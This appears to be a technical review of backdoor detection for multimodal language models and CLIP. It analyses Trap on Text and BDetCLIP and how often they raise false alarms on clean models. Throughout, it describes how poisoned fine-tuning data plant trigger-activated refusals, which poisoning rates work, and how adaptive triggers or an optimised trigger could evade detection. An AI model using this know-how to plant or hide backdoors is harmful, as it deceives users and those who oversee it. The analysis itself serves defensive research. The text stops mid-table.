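# Backdoor detection by text insensitivity, and its false positives on over-confident clean models

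## Backdoors, text insensitivity and detection errors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a small patch in a photograph or an odd word in a sentence. The model works as expected on other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers. Newer work also covers multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which take an image and a text question and write an answer.

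Some detectors for these models change the text of the question and raise an alarm if the answer hardly changes or the model stays unusually confident, on the theory that a trigger in the image controls the output. But an output can be insensitive to the text without an attack, so the value of an alarm depends on how often clean models, those with no planted backdoor, behave the same way.

### How poisoned data plant a backdoor

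An MLLM has three main parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a projection layer converts those features into a form the language model can take as input, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, each with an image, a question and the desired answer. Under fine-tuning as a service, a customer uploads the examples and the provider runs the training. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* that the provider has little control over what those examples contain. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding marked images with chosen answers to the data, without access to the model's parameters.

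OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning on images as well as text in 2024 (*Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API*), but it has since begun to close its fine-tuning platform. Even active customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, according to a notice in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Microsoft told customers that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o. The attack does not depend on any one vendor, because anyone who fine-tunes an openly available model on data from strangers runs the same risk.

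In one experiment from the benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025), researchers added 1,000 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean training examples, a poisoning rate of about 5%. Each poisoned image carried a 30-by-30-pixel patch of random noise at a random position. The researchers left the questions unchanged but replaced every answer in the poisoned examples with the same sentence, an apology that the assistant could not follow the instruction. After they fine-tuned the language model and projection layer on the mixture, the model produced exactly that sentence for 99.3% of images with the patch and 0.1% of images without it. A user who never showed it the patch would have little reason to suspect a backdoor, because the model also scored 75.2 on a standard visual question-answering test, against 76.7 for the original model.

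Planting a backdoor does not always work this well. With only about 200 poisoned examples (1%), the same patch produced the refusal in 0.0% of cases on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5.2% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At the same poisoning rate, a different trigger, a faint cartoon image blended over the whole picture, reached 97.3% and 64.3% on these two models. A model trained on poisoned data may therefore have no working backdoor, which matters when deciding which models count as backdoored in a test.

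### Why the question stops mattering

Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. Write v for the image, q for the question and a for the answer, and mark the triggered image and the attacker's answer with an asterisk. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, write the loss on poisoned data as a sum of two averages, which for a model that assigns probabilities p comes to:

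loss = average over clean examples of −log p(a | v, q) + average over poisoned examples of −log p(a* | v*, q)

In the clean part, the right answer depends on the question. "How many cats are there?" and "What colour is the sofa?" need different answers for the same picture, so a model that ignored the question would have a higher loss. In the poisoned part, a* is the same sentence throughout. Once the model has recognised the patch, it can reach the minimum loss of zero there by giving a* a probability of one, without using the question q.

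This shows that the model can ignore the question, not that it must. The poisoned examples cover a finite set of questions, and the loss does not constrain the model's response to others, so whether the refusal extends to new questions has to be tested. *BackdoorVLM* tested this with new questions that GPT-4o had written about images outside the training set, so the 99.3% figure reflects some generalisation, at least to ordinary questions.

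Measurements of attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next token, also provide evidence, but it is less consistent. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues planted a similar backdoor in LLaVA-v1.5-7B using ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. They poisoned 10% of the examples, with "I can't answer this question" as the target, and the trigger then worked 98.66% of the time. When the model answered, a larger share of its attention went to the image for triggered inputs than for clean ones, which is consistent with a shortcut from patch to refusal. In their 2025 paper, Rong and colleagues had also found that attention concentrated on the patch itself, and they used that pattern to build a filter for poisoned training data. Liu and colleagues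 later tested the filter on three models with patch triggers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are truly poisoned, was 97.87 out of 100 on InternVL2.5 but 25.05 on Qwen3-VL and 6.71 on LLaVA-NeXT. The case for text insensitivity therefore has to rest mainly on what the models output, because backdoored models do not reliably concentrate attention on the patch.

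Some backdoors leave part of the answer dependent on the text. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats targeted refusal and content insertion as separate attack goals. In the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark's version of insertion, the model answers the question normally and then appends a fixed phrase, so most of the output still depends on the text. Another backdoor in the benchmark makes the model respond as if every triggered image were the Mona Lisa, and its answer may also change with the question. Text insensitivity is the expected symptom of a fixed-answer backdoor, so a detector that relies on it has a weaker theoretical basis against other kinds.

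### What a detector judges, and how it errs

An input-level detector checks whether an input contains a trigger. It runs while the model is in use, and both *SCALE-UP* (2023) and *TED++* (2025) compare it to a firewall. A model-level detector checks whether the model contains a backdoor, and a defender who gets a positive result can decline to use the model or try to repair it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds a third approach, inspecting the training data, which includes the attention filters just described.

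The word "clean" can describe an input or a model. A clean input has no trigger, and it may go to a backdoored model or a clean one. The correct verdicts are as follows.

| Model | Input | Correct input-level verdict | Correct model-level verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Contains the trigger | Alarm | Alarm |
| Backdoored | Clean | No alarm | Alarm |
| Clean | Any | No alarm | No alarm |

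It follows from the last row that any alarm an input-level detector raises on a clean model is false. A clean model has no backdoor to activate, so nothing in an input counts as a trigger, even an attacker's patch.

At a fixed alarm threshold, two rates describe a detector's errors. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs it flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered inputs it flags. If a detector flags 30 of 1,000 clean inputs and 950 of 1,000 triggered ones, its FPR is 3% and its TPR is 95%. For a model-level detector, the definitions are the same with models in place of inputs, so estimating the rates takes many models, because each adds only one observation. On a clean model, an input-level detector has an FPR but no TPR, because there are no triggered inputs to find.

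A stricter threshold lowers the FPR but usually lowers the TPR too. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarises how well the score separates triggered inputs from clean ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

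A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the FPR that a user would accept. Suppose that 10% of clean inputs score as more suspicious than every triggered input, and the other 90% score as less suspicious. The AUROC is then 0.90, but at any threshold that keeps the FPR below 10%, the detector catches no triggered inputs. Text-insensitivity scores could plausibly be distributed this way if a minority of clean inputs have answers that barely depend on the question.

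In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two input-level detectors, TeCo and SCALE-UP, on backdoored and clean image classifiers. Against a patch-type backdoor, the AUROC was 0.81 for TeCo and 0.79 for SCALE-UP. On a clean model, the values were 0.45 and 0.51. Two other attacks gave the same pattern, and no clean-model value exceeded 0.51. Huang and colleagues conclude that many legitimate inputs may be rejected if the model is clean, and they recommend a model-level check before using an input-level detector. The recommendation is sensible, but we can't tell from the AUROC how many inputs would be rejected. An AUROC near 0.5 is expected when there is no backdoor to separate triggered inputs from clean ones, and it is compatible with an FPR of 1% or 60%, depending on the threshold. The experiments also used image classifiers, so they did not test text perturbations.

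### Entropy, confidence and calibration

Detectors that look for unusual confidence need a way to measure it, and the common choice is output entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over its possible outputs. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

in units called nats. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.99 × 0.01005 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056 nats. A model that gives four options equal probabilities has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.386 nats, the maximum for four options. The maximum grows with the number of options, so raw entropies from tasks with different numbers of choices are not directly comparable.

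An MLLM chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and so it has an entropy at every step. Rong and colleagues average these step-by-step values over the whole answer, and Trap on Text, the detector they propose, compares the average before and after it scrambles the question. (The attention filter in their 2025 paper also computes an entropy, but over regions of the image. That quantity measures where the model's attention goes and says nothing directly about how sure the model is of its answer.)

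Low entropy means high confidence, whether or not the model is right. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gives, and accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. Calibration is the agreement between the two. For example, about 80% of the answers to which a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.8 are correct. A model that averages 0.98 confidence with 85% accuracy is over-confident by 13 percentage points.

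A model can also be very confident and well calibrated. In the experiments of Rong and colleagues, a backdoored InternVL2.5-8B still answered 98.07% of clean ScienceQA questions correctly. A calibrated model with that accuracy would have to assign its answers an average probability of about 0.98, and with two options a split of 0.98 to 0.02 has an entropy of only 0.098 nats. Low entropy on familiar questions may therefore reflect nothing more than competence. (The similar term "calibration set" refers to something else, the clean examples that a defender uses to choose an alarm threshold.)

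### From insensitivity to a backdoor

The argument behind these detectors runs from effect to cause. A fixed-answer backdoor makes the output insensitive to the text, the detector observes insensitivity, and so it reports a backdoor. Whether that is a good inference depends on a comparison, which Bayes' rule makes exact for a single input:

odds of a trigger after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (TPR ÷ FPR)

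If a detector flags 99% of triggered inputs and 1% of clean ones, an alarm multiplies the odds that the input contains a trigger by 99. If it still flags 99% of triggered inputs but also flags half of clean ones, the factor falls to about 2. If it flags both equally often, the factor is 1 and the alarm carries no information, even when the insensitivity looks dramatic. The odds before the alarm also matter, since most alarms can be false when attacks are rare.

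Experiments that plant a backdoor and then detect it measure the TPR. They can also measure an FPR on clean inputs to the same backdoored model, but that rate may not hold for a clean model fine-tuned on different data for a different task. A defender who does not know whether the model has a backdoor needs both FPRs. If the model is clean, only the FPR on clean models determines how many legitimate users the detector turns away.

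## Randomising the question while the image stays fixed

Trap on Text (ToT) is an input-level detector that tests text insensitivity directly. It keeps the image, replaces every token of the question with a random token, and compares the model's new answer with its original one. Rong and colleagues published it in March 2026 in the Proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They designed it for a company that runs a fine-tuning service and wants to stop triggered inputs while a customer's model is in use.

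The reported results look close to perfect, with hardly any attack succeeding and no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. How good they are depends on how ToT combines its two signals and how the authors scored clean inputs that raised an alarm, and the paper leaves both unclear.

### The attention measurement behind the method

The idea came from the finding that a backdoored LLaVA gives a larger share of its attention to the image when the trigger is present. Rong and colleagues computed this share for each layer of the language model, from the attention that the answer token gave to each part of the input:

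image share = attention to image tokens ÷ (attention to image tokens + attention to text tokens)

They write the consequence of the supposed shortcut from image to output as an approximate equation:

output(v*, q) ≈ output(v*, q′) for all questions q and q′

where v* is an image with the trigger.

The measurement is much weaker than the equation. Their plot of the image's share of attention has an axis that ends at 0.5, so text tokens apparently still received about half of the attention or more, even for triggered inputs. Clean inputs produce ordinary answers and triggered inputs produce refusals, so the compared tokens differ in wording as well as in the image they respond to. Both sets of measurements come from the backdoored model, so we don't know how high the image's share goes in a clean model on harmless questions that mostly require looking at the picture.

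None of this undermines the detector, because ToT does not use attention. It checks the equation's prediction about outputs against the model's outputs.

*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern using a different method. It removes the text or the image altogether and compares the model's next-token probabilities over the first five steps of the answer. The paper reports that triggered inputs keep the output unusually close to the attacker's target when one of the two is missing. The evidence is qualitative, a set of plotted examples, but it covers triggers in text as well as in images.

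### Two scores from one random prompt

Take a question of the kind found in ScienceQA: a map with one country highlighted, the question "Which country is highlighted?" and four lettered options. Write the prompt as a sequence of m tokens, q = (q₁, …, qₘ). ToT draws a random token from the model's vocabulary for each position, which gives

q̃ = (w₁, …, wₘ)

The random prompt is gibberish of the same length as the real one. If the real prompt included answer options and an instruction to reply with a letter, the random prompt lacks them. The model answers twice from the same image, producing *a* with the real prompt and *ã* with the random one.

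The first score, textual semantic consistency (TSC), is a yes-or-no check for repeated wording:

Overlap(a, ã) = the set of phrases of at least L tokens that occur in both answers

TSC = 1 if the set contains at least one phrase, and 0 otherwise

If a backdoored model replies "I can't answer this question" both times, the two answers share the whole sentence and TSC is 1. Despite its name, the score compares words, not meanings. "The dog is asleep" and "a sleeping animal" share no phrase, although they mean much the same. If L were as low as three, "two cats in the picture" and "a sofa in the picture" would share enough words to raise an alarm despite their different meanings. Raising L makes accidental matches less common but makes it easier for an attacker to avoid a match by varying the wording.

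The second score compares confidence. With H(pₜ) for the output entropy at step t, the average over the T tokens of an answer is

H(a) = (1/T) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_T)]

and the confidence drift gap is the absolute difference between the two averages:

CDG = |H(a) − H(ã)|

An input counts as suspicious if its CDG is below a threshold τ. The reasoning is that a fine-tuned model is confident about familiar questions and less confident when the question is replaced with gibberish, which makes the gap large. A triggered refusal should come with about the same confidence in both cases, which makes the gap small.

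To support this, Rong and colleagues replaced 10%, 50% and then 100% of the prompt tokens for clean inputs and plotted the average output entropy at each level. The entropy rose as they replaced more of the text. This is good evidence about the typical clean input but much weaker evidence about false alarms, because CDG is a difference within a single input and the plots show each level of corruption as a separate distribution. The whole distribution can move up while a minority of inputs barely change, and those inputs would cause the false alarms.

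CDG does not depend on which answer the model gives. Suppose a clean model gives option A a probability of 0.98 and option B 0.02 for the real question, and the reverse for the random prompt. The text has changed the answer completely, but both distributions have an entropy of 0.098 nats, so CDG is zero and the input looks triggered. Huang, Xie and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which registers this change because it compares the two distributions option by option. In the example, the underlying divergence is 0.595 nats, close to its maximum of ln 2, or 0.693.

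CDG does not depend on the level of confidence. Two very uncertain answers and two very certain ones both give a small gap, so "stable" describes what the score measures better than "over-confident". An over-confident clean model can still produce a small gap, because its probabilities may remain extreme when the question is nonsense.

Averaging entropy over all the answer's tokens also weakens the signal. If gibberish raises the entropy of the first token by 1.2 nats and that token almost determines the next eleven, the average rises by only 0.1 nats.

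ToT needs a second generation for every request, which roughly doubles the computation unless the first answer is very short compared with the prompt. Rong and colleagues describe the method as suitable for black-box use. It works without the model's parameters, but CDG requires token probabilities, so an interface that returns only text would not be enough. Because the prompt is random, a second draw could give a different CDG for the same input, and the paper does not report how often the decision changes.

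### Attack success with and without ToT

Rong and colleagues tested two openly available MLLMs, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. They fine-tuned both on ScienceQA and on IconQA, a set of questions about abstract diagrams, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They poisoned 10% of the training examples by adding a trigger to the image and making a fixed refusal the target answer. They used one of two standard triggers, either BadNet, a local patch, or Blended, a change spread over the whole image.

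The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target answer. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free questions answered correctly. All values are percentages.

| Model | Trigger | Test set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToT | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ToT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | BadNet | ScienceQA | 98.66 | 0.00 | 90.23 | 90.22 |
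| LLaVA | BadNet | IconQA | 91.19 | 0.00 | 82.08 | 82.08 |
| LLaVA | Blended | ScienceQA | 99.70 | 0.00 | 89.89 | 89.89 |
| LLaVA | Blended | IconQA | 99.77 | 0.00 | 83.34 | 83.34 |
| InternVL | BadNet | ScienceQA | 98.90 | 0.12 | 98.07 | 98.07 |
| InternVL | BadNet | IconQA | 94.49 | 0.30 | 96.77 | 96.77 |
| InternVL | Blended | ScienceQA | 99.55 | 0.00 | 98.22 | 98.22 |
| InternVL | Blended | IconQA | 100.00 | 0.00 | 96.60 | 96.60 |

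ToT does not change what the model writes, so the drop in attack success must come from counting flagged inputs as stopped. On that assumption, the worst result, a drop from 94.49% to 0.30%, means that ToT flagged about 99.7% of the inputs on which the attack had worked, which is an excellent TPR among successful attacks.

The paper compares ToT with three defences that try to clean the image before it reaches the model: DiffPure, ZIP and SampDetox. None of them brought attack success below 69% in any of the eight settings, and they usually lowered clean accuracy by several points. On LLaVA with the patch trigger and ScienceQA, ZIP reduced attack success to 69.26% and clean accuracy to 76.75%. The comparison is fair on attack success, but clean accuracy is harder to interpret because a purifier harms performance by altering inputs and so changing answers, while a detector harms it by rejecting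 inputs.

Rong and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate on ScienceQA. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, attack success with ToT was 1.38% for the patch and 0.98% for the blended trigger. With 1% poisoned, it was 4.77% and 1.67%. They describe this as robustness to weak backdoors, but they do not report attack success without ToT at these rates, so it is unclear how much ToT helped. If the patch backdoor worked almost every time without ToT, a rate of 4.77% means that ToT caught about 95% of the successful attacks. But 4.77% could also be nearly the whole effect of a backdoor that hardly worked. This is plausible because a patch in 1% of the training examples had no measurable effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B in the *BackdoorVLM* experiments, although the data and training differed.

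### Both signals, or either one

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how TSC and CDG combine. In the first, both signals must be present for an input to count as triggered. The method description classes an input with TSC = 0 as benign, and a "suspicious" input as triggered if its CDG is also below τ. In the overview diagram, a shared phrase likewise makes an input "suspicious", and stable confidence then makes it "certainly" a backdoor.

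Rong and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They tested ToT with TSC only, CDG only, both and neither. They write that TSC alone misses backdoors whose outputs vary while their confidence stays stable, that CDG alone has its own failures, and that the combination detects a broader range of attacks than either.

An and-rule flags an input only when TSC and CDG both flag it, so at the same L and τ it can never catch an attack that one of them misses. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 triggered inputs, TSC flags 90, CDG flags 80, and both flag 75. The and-rule catches 75, while an or-rule, which raises an alarm for either signal, catches 90 + 80 − 75 = 95. The or-rule also raises more false alarms. If TSC flags 5 of 1,000 clean inputs and CDG flags 60, with 2 in common, the and-rule gives 2 false alarms and the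 or-rule gives 63.

The ablation reports the average of clean accuracy and (100 − attack success), which the paper abbreviates as TP (not to be confused with true positives). An and-rule could still improve this score by reducing false alarms, provided that false alarms lower clean accuracy. That improvement would come from rejecting fewer legitimate inputs, so the explanation about missed attacks would still be wrong.

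Even this rescue probably fails on the data that Rong and colleagues used. In their 2025 paper on filtering training data, they used the same two models and both test sets, and told the model to answer with the letter of the correct option. Their ScienceQA test set had 2,017 questions. Nearly all the clean accuracies they later reported for ToT on ScienceQA correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 2,017, so the set-up was very likely the same. A one-letter answer cannot contain a phrase of two or more tokens, so if L is at least 2, TSC never flags a clean one-letter answer. Adding CDG under an and-rule then cannot remove false alarms and can only make the method miss attacks that TSC catches. TSC alone would therefore score at least as well as the full method, contrary to the ablation results.

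An or-rule therefore fits the ablation best, unless L or τ differed between the variants. It would also mean that CDG caused every false alarm on a one-letter answer on these test sets.

The answer format also makes the benchmark easier than it looks. If every legitimate answer is one letter and the attacker's answer is a sentence, flagging any output longer than a few characters would stop these attacks without a second prompt. The near-zero attack success in the table is therefore weak evidence of how TSC would perform on a task with long answers, where clean outputs can also share phrases. This overlap is most serious when the prompt is always the same and the answers follow a template.

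### Attacks designed to evade the two scores

Rong and colleagues tried two attacks aimed at ToT. In the first, the attacker chose the target answer for each poisoned example at random from a set of paraphrases, so that the model would have no single sentence to repeat. The paper's examples are "I'm not able to help with this question" and "I'm sorry, but I can't give you an answer", whose only shared word is "I'm". ToT reduced attack success from 97.67% to 3.78% for the patch trigger and from 99.31% to 4.54% for the blended trigger, so it still caught at least 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

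CDG should still work against this attack. If a model is equally likely to produce any of four paraphrases, its uncertainty over the whole answer is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, which is about 0.14 nats per token for an answer of about ten tokens. The model is less confident than one with a single target sentence, but it is about equally uncertain for the real prompt and the random one, so CDG stays small.

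The effect on TSC is less clear. If the model always picks the most probable next token, it may repeat one paraphrase, in which case the attack doesn't really test TSC. If it samples, the two answers will often differ. Rong and colleagues do not say how they generated answers. If the answers did vary, a detection rate above 95% would be hard to explain under an and-rule unless L is very short. The result is therefore some further evidence for an or-rule, but it is not conclusive.

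The second attack's trigger combined a visual pattern in the image with an unrelated word, such as "banana", at the end of the question. Attack success fell from 32.02% to 4.46% with the patch, and from 21.76% to 0.69% with the blended pattern. Rong and colleagues conclude that ToT works whichever input carries the trigger.

This conclusion doesn't follow, and the result is odd. ToT replaces every token of the prompt, including "banana", so a backdoor that needed both parts would not trigger on the random prompt. The model would refuse the original prompt and give some ordinary response to the random one, with different wording and probably different confidence. Both scores would then indicate a clean input, and ToT should miss most of these attacks. Instead it caught about 86% of the successful ones with the patch and 97% with the blended pattern.

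The most likely explanation is that the image alone was enough to activate the backdoor in those cases. If the pattern and the word always appeared together in the poisoned examples, nothing in training taught the model to require both. The paper does not report a test with the pattern but without the word, which would show whether this happened. ToT may instead have been flagging many inputs, triggered or not, and ruling that out would require measuring the FPR.

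The attack was also weak to begin with, working on fewer than a third of the inputs, and much stronger versions exist. In experiments by Huang, Xie and colleagues, backdoors that need a trigger in both the image and the text still succeeded 81.3% of the time on average after the defender cleaned the training data with the attention filter from Rong and colleagues' 2025 paper, and 71.8% after cleaning with TCAP. They did not test ToT in that comparison. ToT's formulas imply that it would fail against a backdoor that reliably needs its text trigger, but this is untested.

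### What unchanged accuracy implies about false positives

ToT left clean accuracy unchanged to two decimal places in seven of the eight main settings and in all four settings of the adaptive tests. In the remaining setting, the figures were 90.22% and 90.23%. A single question on a test of 2,017 is worth about 0.05 points, so this smaller difference is presumably due to rounding or a slip. Rong and colleagues take the unchanged accuracy as evidence that the detector has little effect on legitimate users. Whether it supports that conclusion depends on what happened to clean inputs that raised an alarm.

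One way to score flagged clean questions is as errors, because the user does not get an answer. This would be consistent with the paper's attack success rate, which treats flagged triggered inputs as stopped. In that case, the table implies that the eight models gave about 30,000 correct answers to clean questions, based on the test-set sizes in the 2025 paper, and that none of them raised an alarm. Even then, the FPR would not be fully known, since flagging a wrong answer does not lower accuracy. LLaVA got 17.92% of the clean IconQA questions wrong in the patch experiment, and ToT could have flagged all of them without changing the score.

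Clean accuracy may instead measure whether the model's answer was right, regardless of whether the detector raised an alarm. ToT never edits an answer, so clean accuracy would then stay the same at any FPR from 0% to 100%. A detector that flagged every input would have an attack success rate of zero and the same clean accuracy as the undefended model. On LLaVA with the patch trigger and ScienceQA, this detector's combined score would be (90.23 + 100) ÷ 2, or 95.115, compared with the 95.11 reported for ToT.

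The two uncertainties interact, as the following table shows for a fixed L and τ.

| Decision rule | If flagged clean inputs count as errors | If alarms do not affect clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals needed | No correct clean answer showed both signals. The combination can beat a single signal only through fewer false alarms. | The FPR is unknown. The combination cannot beat either signal alone. |
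| Either signal enough | No correct clean answer showed either signal. The combination can beat a single signal by catching more attacks. | The FPR is unknown. The combination can beat a single signal by catching more attacks. |

The top-right combination conflicts with the ablation, and the one-letter answers make the top-left one unlikely. That leaves the or-rule, with either an extremely low FPR on correct answers or no information about the FPR. Such a low FPR is possible, because a model that always produces the same refusal may have a gap extremely close to zero, and a very small τ could then separate it from clean inputs whose entropy rises even slightly. But the paper would have to report τ and the distribution of CDG on clean inputs to show this.

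Rong and colleagues did report enough to estimate false positives for their earlier filter. On ScienceQA with LLaVA, 98.82% of the training examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found 94.69% of the poisoned ones. With 10% of 6,218 examples poisoned, that is about 7 false positives among 5,596 clean examples, or 0.13%. The same calculation for InternVL gives about 50, or 0.9%. These rates can't be applied to ToT, because they come from a different method and were measured on training data, but precision and recall for ToT would have settled most of the questions above. For text classifiers, *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) evaluates defences at a fixed false positive rate on clean data, so a detector cannot do well just by flagging more inputs.

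The values of L and τ are missing too, which makes the results difficult to reproduce. Rong and colleagues have a public repository for ToT, but it has one commit and no releases, and its front page contains only the abstract, a figure and the citation, without the two settings or the decision rule. The paper also claims that ToT needs no clean reference data. That is true of the calculation for a single input, but choosing a sensible τ requires some knowledge of how clean inputs score. Huang, Xie and colleagues make this requirement explicit in their detector. They warn that unusual harmless inputs can resemble triggered ones, and they use a small set of clean examples as a reference and a second set of harmless but altered or noisy inputs to set the threshold.

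The largest gap in the reported experiments is that Rong and colleagues tested clean inputs only on models that contained a backdoor. They did not run ToT on a model fine-tuned on unpoisoned data. Most customers of a fine-tuning service presumably upload clean data, and the paper does not measure how many false alarms ToT would raise on their models.

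## Changing class descriptions in image–text matching models

CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It does not write answers, so a defender cannot compare two replies as Trap on Text does, but they can still change the text and see how the scores move. BDetCLIP is an input-level detector that works this way. Niu, He and colleagues (2025) presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*. The measurements below come from a 2024 preprint, *BDetCLIP*, and a revised version from later that year that added further attacks.

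### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector. Training on about 400 million captioned images from the internet brings the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. To classify a photograph, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image vector.

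An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training pairs in which the image carries a trigger and the caption names a target class. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 pairs, including 1,500 (0.3%) that they had poisoned. With ant, banana or basketball as the target and the standard "a photo of" sentences as class descriptions, the model assigned 97.1% to 99.8% of triggered images to the target class.

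### The BDetCLIP score

BDetCLIP uses two kinds of text for each class. For the first, GPT-4 writes several sentences about the class's visible features, such as a goldfish's colour and fins. For the second, GPT-4 writes one short sentence unrelated to the class, and the defender appends it to the standard sentence. For goldfish, the result might be "a photo of a goldfish" followed by a remark about sunlight on a busy street.

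Write v for the image's vector, dⱼ for the average vector of the relevant descriptions of class j, and rⱼ for the vector of the text with the unrelated sentence. The score is

Ω(v) = Σⱼ [cos(v, dⱼ) − cos(v, rⱼ)]

where the sum runs over all the classes. BDetCLIP flags the image if Ω is below a threshold ε, which the defender sets using a small calibration set.

The following example uses invented numbers for a goldfish photograph and three classes, with banana as the attacker's target.

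| Class | Clean photograph | Same photograph with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06 | 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01 |
| Banana | 0.19 − 0.15 = 0.04 | 0.27 − 0.28 = −0.01 |
| Bus | 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03 | 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02 |
| Ω | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With ε set to 0.05, BDetCLIP would flag only the triggered version. Niu and colleagues attribute the small total to the trigger being a simple pixel pattern, which has no meaning that a detailed description could match. An image dominated by the pattern therefore gains little from relevant text and loses little from irrelevant text.

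Positive and negative differences cancel, so a small Ω does not always mean that an image is insensitive to the text. For example, a clean image with differences of 0.12, −0.06 and −0.04 also totals 0.02, although changing the text affected it more than it affected either image in the table. The rule also flags large negative totals.

The formula can be simplified. If every vector is scaled to length 1, cosine similarity is just the dot product, and the sum becomes

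Ω(v) = v · D, where D = Σⱼ (dⱼ − rⱼ)

D depends only on the texts. BDetCLIP therefore divides CLIP's image space with a single linear boundary, and the defender can compute its direction before any image arrives. For the same reason, every class counts equally in the score Ω. On ImageNet-1K, a standard test set of photographs with 1,000 classes, raising the difference for the correct class by 0.1 changes Ω only as much as raising every class's difference by 0.0001. Most of the classes have nothing to do with any given picture, so Ω mostly measures how the image matches descriptions of things it does not show.

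Over-confidence is less likely to cause false alarms here than in Trap on Text. CLIP divides similarities by a temperature when converting them to class probabilities, and a lower temperature makes the model more confident. Ω uses the similarities before this division, so changing the temperature doesn't affect it. Fine-tuning can still change Ω by moving the image and text vectors.

### AUROC on three image collections

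The main tests used a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the ImageNet-1K, Food-101 (dishes) and Caltech-101 (objects) datasets. Triggers appeared in 30% of the test images, or 15,000 of 50,000 for ImageNet-1K. Niu and colleagues used patch and blended triggers. On ImageNet-1K they also tried a "label-consistent" version of each, which adds the trigger only to training images that already show the target class.

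The table compares BDetCLIP with three detectors that alter the image and leave the text unchanged. STRIP superimposes other images on the input, SCALE-UP amplifies its pixel values, and TeCo applies corruptions such as noise and blur. The AUROC values are averaged over four attacks for ImageNet-1K and two for the other datasets.

| Test set | Target class | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
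| ImageNet-1K | Ant | 0.421 | 0.716 | 0.945 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet-1K | Banana | 0.459 | 0.743 | 0.890 | 0.946 |
| ImageNet-1K | Basketball | 0.437 | 0.715 | 0.881 | 0.975 |
| Food-101 | Baklava | 0.569 | 0.720 | 0.892 | 0.959 |
| Caltech-101 | Dalmatian | 0.770 | 0.609 | 0.775 | 0.983 |

BDetCLIP has the best average in every row, and its lowest single result is 0.930. TeCo beat it in three of the sixteen individual comparisons, all on ImageNet-1K with blended triggers. BDetCLIP processed the 50,000 ImageNet-1K images in just over three minutes, while TeCo took more than ten and a half hours.

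On ImageNet-1K, STRIP's average AUROCs are below 0.5, the level of chance. With banana as the target class, its AUROC against the blended trigger was 0.111, which means that it ranked a randomly chosen triggered image as less suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 89% of the time. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.889.

A defender could not use the reversed rule without knowing the attack. Against the patch trigger with the same target, STRIP's AUROC was 0.772, so the reversed rule would score 0.228. Whether reversing the rule helps also depends on the model. When Niu and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on about three million captioned images, STRIP's AUROC was 0.061 for the patch trigger and 0.005 for the blended trigger. The Food-101 results may contain a related error. The first preprint gives STRIP 0.244 for the patch trigger and 0.893 for the blended trigger,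 while the revised preprint swaps these values, which fits the ImageNet-1K pattern better.

BDetCLIP did much worse against BadCLIP, an attack designed specifically for CLIP, with an AUROC of 0.694 compared with STRIP's 0.794. After the model was repaired with a method called CleanCLIP, the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time, but BDetCLIP's AUROC rose to 0.909. The paper presents this combination as the strongest available defence against BadCLIP. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one target class, and a defender would have to retrain the model, which BDetCLIP is meant to avoid. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker could use its findings to bypass the detector, and leaves such attacks to future work. The linear form of Ω suggests that an attacker could optimise the trigger to keep v · D in the normal range.

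### How much the wording matters

The random text strongly affects the results. Niu and colleagues varied the maximum length of the unrelated sentence, with ant as the target class, and measured the AUROC again.

| Maximum length | Patch | Blended | Patch, label-consistent | Blended, label-consistent |
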